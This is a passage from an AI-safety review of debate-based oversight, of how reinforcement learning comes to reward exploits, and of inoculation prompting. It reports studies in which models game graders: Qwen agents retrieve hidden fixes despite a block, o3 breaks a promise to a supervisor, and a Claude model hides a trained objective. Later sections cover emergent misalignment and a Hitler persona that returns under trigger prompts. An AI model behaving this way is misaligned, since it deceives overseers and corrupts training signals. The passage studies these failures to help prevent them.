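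The equilibrium argument doesn't guarantee an honest critic in every debate. When the solution is correct, no true criticism would win, so the critic does better with any bluff that has a chance of success than by conceding. Honesty would be the better strategy in that situation only if the rules rewarded a justified concession. Kenton and colleagues tried a version that allowed draws, but in preliminary runs it did no better than training without a critic.

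Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the solution. They measured how well weaker judges labelled stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems, without training any of the models. Debate helped in three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the false negative rate barely changed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test for both problems before relying on a debate.

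### What the judge has to get right

The honest side wins a debate if it can find the flaw in the other side's argument, or show that the argument is too fragile, and the judge then decides the remaining question correctly more often than not. This has to hold for every question a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards. The trials with people and the mathematics training support this only on average, and only for some judges and tasks. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the verdict depends on more than the content of an argument. None of these trials used prover-estimator debate or its successor, so the stability condition remains theoretical.

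The assumption about steering is the least tested. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended fixed statements, so their study provides little evidence about what happens when a debater can look for claims the judge will get wrong. Kenton and colleagues' debaters could look for the judge's weaknesses, and the critic found one, a preference for length.

Developers could directly measure how often judges err on the questions that matter, which are those on which trained debates end. They could record these questions, have experts with more time answer a sample, and compare the experts' answers with the judges'. The comparison would miss any mistakes that the experts share with the judges.

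## What a model learns from rewarded exploits

The behaviour that earns the most reward may not be the one a model has when training ends, and the model may also learn other things along the way. For example, a model that earns reward by storing test answers might learn only to do that, or it might learn a general policy of pleasing graders and apply it elsewhere.

One view is that training eventually produces whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Each round makes higher-reward behaviour more likely, so with enough training the model's starting habits should stop mattering. Cotra's argument that models will learn to mislead their evaluators depends on something like this view.

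Turner (2022) disagrees in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens what the model was already doing when the reward arrived, so a behaviour the model never tries gets no reward, however high that reward would have been. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms always reach the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the conditions of those proofs don't hold for real systems, which can't try everything. If they did hold for people, your brain could force you to cross the world to take cocaine because the reward would be so high.

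### Starting habits and the length of training

A small mathematical model suggests that each view is right about a different stage of training. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), an AI system can work honestly, use an exploit or fail. Honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and so earns 0.8 on average, while the exploit always works and earns 1. At each step, training changes the system's internal score for each behaviour in proportion to:

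probability of the behaviour × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the system starts out working honestly 10% of the time, using the exploit 1% of the time and failing otherwise. The average reward is 0.09. Honest work gets a push of 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071, and the exploit gets 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009. The exploit earns a higher reward, but the system tries honest work ten times as often, so honest work gets nearly eight times the push and the system learns it first.

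Later, suppose the model works honestly 99% of the time and uses the exploit the other 1%. The average reward is now 0.802, slightly more than honest work earns, so training makes honest work slightly less likely and the exploit slightly more likely. The exploit then slowly replaces honest work. By the same formula, an exploit that starts this stage at 0.1% of attempts needs about nine times as much training to reach half of them as one that starts at 1%. Whether that delay is enough depends on when the developer stops training.

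Chance also affects whether a model learns an exploit, because real training uses a limited number of sampled attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs happened to find the exploit early and learned it, even from starting points that looked safe in calculations based on averages.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a real training run in which a model was trained to repair software. The Qwen developers had already removed the obvious links to each project's later history, which contained the fix. Late in training, the agents found new ways to retrieve it, some by reconnecting their local copy of the project to the public one. The developers couldn't simply cut off the internet, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation.

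In a second run, a program blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a tool for network access, and told the model that the action was prohibited. The model learned to work longer, from an average of 50 turns per task to 130. The team read through its attempts and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

The two training curves fit the view that training tends to produce whatever behaviour is rewarded, after a delay. In Geodesic's model, the delay occurs because the system rarely tries the exploit. The Qwen developers attribute it to growing ability, since a stronger model can carry out exploits that it couldn't earlier. Either way, a check early in training could have found little wrong.

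### Whether models come to want reward

Turner's main claim is that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make reward its motive. Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens its habits of finding rubbish and putting it away. When it later works out what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

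Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people make that their goal. Training also selects for everything that reliably comes with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for seeking red objects.

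Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Cheating on tests does not establish that preference, because storing test answers may be no more than a habit.

Unlike the robot, which learns about rubbish long before it learns about reward, a language model has already been trained on text about graders, reward models and benchmarks when reinforcement learning begins. Its earliest attempts at a task can therefore include reasoning about the grader, which reward can strengthen like any other habit. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case. The essay also conceded that training on many different tasks might favour thoughts about reward, since these could help with every task, unlike a skill specific to mazes.

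*Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026) turns that concession into a model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the AI system can learn to succeed both ways. It comes to rely mainly on reasoning about reward if that succeeds more often at first, or if it improves faster than the habits specific to each task. Because reasoning about reward also carries over between tasks, more varied training favours it. In the model, even a system that rarely reasons about reward at the start will learn to do so if the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

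This result assumes that thinking about reward helps on average, and that the skill transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. It also leaves out any drawback of the extra reasoning, which could matter when training penalises long answers. Meinke proposes experiments to check the assumptions but has not run them.

### Motives that earn the same reward

When different motives produce the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward, but the starting mixture can determine which one training favours. In another version of Geodesic's model, one pattern of thought leads to completing tasks in order to help, and another leads to completing them for a different reason and to failure when conditions change. Training more strongly reinforces whichever pattern is more common at the start, so its lead grows. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical success rates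 throughout training and behaved differently only afterwards.

A capable AI system may also change its motives by reflecting on them. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, acknowledges that the original essay's approach leaves this out.

### Whose preferences o3 followed

Researchers can separate the motives by making the grader and the user want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders favoured one style of Python code and users another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that writes whatever it thinks the grader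 likes will change its style from one copy to the other, and a model that serves users will change it in the opposite direction.

The documents had to describe parties with conflicting tastes. When documents in preliminary experiments described only one party's taste, models tended to attribute it to the others too, so the researchers couldn't tell which party the models were trying to please.

The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The shift toward the grader was clear in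 two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

In a further test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In the documents, graders rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
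|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it saw any documents, so believing that graders reward finishing didn't make it less honest than it had been. The 9% is more striking because it shows that, by late in training, a belief about the grader was enough to make a model that usually broke its promise keep it most of the time. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

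Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The invented documents never mentioned this exploit. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Learning one exploit seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

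The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the model did not always recall the invented beliefs when they were relevant. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, so Turner's claim about ultimate motives remains open. The evidence does count against the idea that these models had learned only habits that make no reference to a grader.

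Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Claude Fable 5's internal representations. Anthropic found that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

### Exploiting errors that training never rewarded

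A model that aims for whatever its grader rewards can exploit weaknesses it has never practised on. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models. According to these documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and left the other five out of this stage.

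The model began exploiting the five as well. It also exploited new errors that it read about in a news article while answering an unrelated question. The behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly scored them highly, so the model had apparently learned to do whatever it believed would score well. Models that had the same later training but were never trained on the documents did this much less.

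In Zhang's study, the rewarded bugs were unrelated, so training had no general habit to strengthen. Here, a belief about the grader connected the errors. Even if a developer fixed all 47, the model would still be disposed to exploit the next one it learned about.

At first the model sometimes admitted its objective when asked. The team trained it to stop admitting this, and it went on exploiting the errors. Four groups of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its training data identified the objective, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

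The experiment shows that a model can learn such an objective, but not that ordinary training often teaches it. Marks and colleagues told the model about the errors and showed it examples of exploiting them before reinforcement learning. The model still learned the objective in a run without the examples.

### From exploits to wider misconduct

Rewarded exploits may also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with graders. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

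Reward hacking can have a similar effect. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic training set-up. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models became misaligned beyond the tasks on which they had learned to cheat. Ordinary safety training on conversations removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled conversations, but as much as 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

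MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model still uses the exploit and earns the reward, but it is no longer breaking a rule. When the researchers tested these models without telling them the exploit was allowed, misalignment was 75% to 90% lower than in models trained without inoculation prompting. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

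### Why permission might help

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing that cheating tends to go with other bad conduct, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens that other conduct too. Permission to cheat breaks the association, because following an instruction doesn't imply anything bad about the model. Højmark and colleagues say that permission helps by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward.

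Other researchers think the model may simply learn when to misbehave. If every rewarded exploit comes with a statement of permission, the model can tie its bad behaviour to that statement, and it will then behave well in any test that omits it. On this account, inoculation mostly shifts the misconduct to situations that ordinary tests don't cover.

Putting the statement back is a way to test the two explanations. If permission had stopped the model from learning any wider misconduct, restoring the statement should do little beyond allowing the original exploit. In a small experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, a researcher trained a Llama model on risky financial advice with various inoculation prompts. The prompts that best prevented misconduct in ordinary tests also revived it most strongly when he used them again.

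### When the misconduct returns

Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem in several larger models. In one experiment, they used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 personal questions with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without the prompt, this training had taught the model to identify as Hitler whenever a question used a certain format.

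| Response, with the format present | Not inoculated | Inoculated, no prompt in the test | Inoculated, same prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its name as Hitler | 31% | Almost never | Nearly 100% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler under prompts other than the training prompt. One such prompt told them to be funny while roleplaying, and another told them never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the original instruction. The results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

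In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model also gave misaligned answers when the prompt called it a direct, honest assistant, while neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. This is stronger evidence of misalignment than misbehaviour under the malicious prompt, which could simply reflect the model following that prompt.

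Later work has begun to explain which prompts act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that revive the most misconduct produce internal activity in the model closest to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts how much misconduct a prompt revives better than similarity in wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a newer version of the technique built around an invented word. Every prompt containing the word increased misconduct, and telling the model that the word did not apply often failed to prevent this.

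It is uncertain how much of this applies to Anthropic's training, because Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained models on text that other models had written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately false trivia answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored, compared with 21.6% after it learned from another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning also lowered the rate under the inoculation prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was 3.1% with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an experiment without it.

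Anthropic's set-up had both of these advantages, and Dubiński and colleagues think models associate reward hacking with evil less strongly than they do a Nazi persona. The researchers therefore expect inoculation to work better in that set-up than in most of their own experiments. But they did not test reinforcement learning, and the 75% to 90% reduction comes from tests run without the inoculation prompt.

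### If some blind spots remain

A developer who can't remove every blind spot can still influence which exploits a model learns and what it learns from them. Removing examples of an exploit from the data used before reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to try it at first. If Geodesic's model is roughly right, this delays the exploit by a large factor. Removing the examples doesn't prevent the exploit, so the developer should check approved work most closely late in training, when the Qwen team's agents found their new routes.

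If the developer knows about an exploit and can block it, blocking it is better than permitting it with an inoculation prompt. Inoculation leaves the reward unchanged, so the model still learns to cheat in training and gets less practice at the real task. Inoculation makes more sense when the exploit is likely to earn reward anyway. The developer should then test the model with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, including ones that state the opposite. The tests should cover agentic tasks as well as conversation.

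Unknown blind spots need a different test. The developer could keep a few known evaluator errors out of training, as Marks and colleagues did, and see whether the model starts to exploit them. If it does, it has probably learned something more general than the tricks that earned reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training, because a sudden shift towards the grader could mean that the grader has begun rewarding something its designers don't want. Nobody has yet shown that this warning would come early enough to be useful.

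Penalising visible reasoning about cheating can hide the reasoning without stopping the cheating. A developer who finds such reasoning does better to use it to locate the blind spot, then fix the evaluator or block the exploit.
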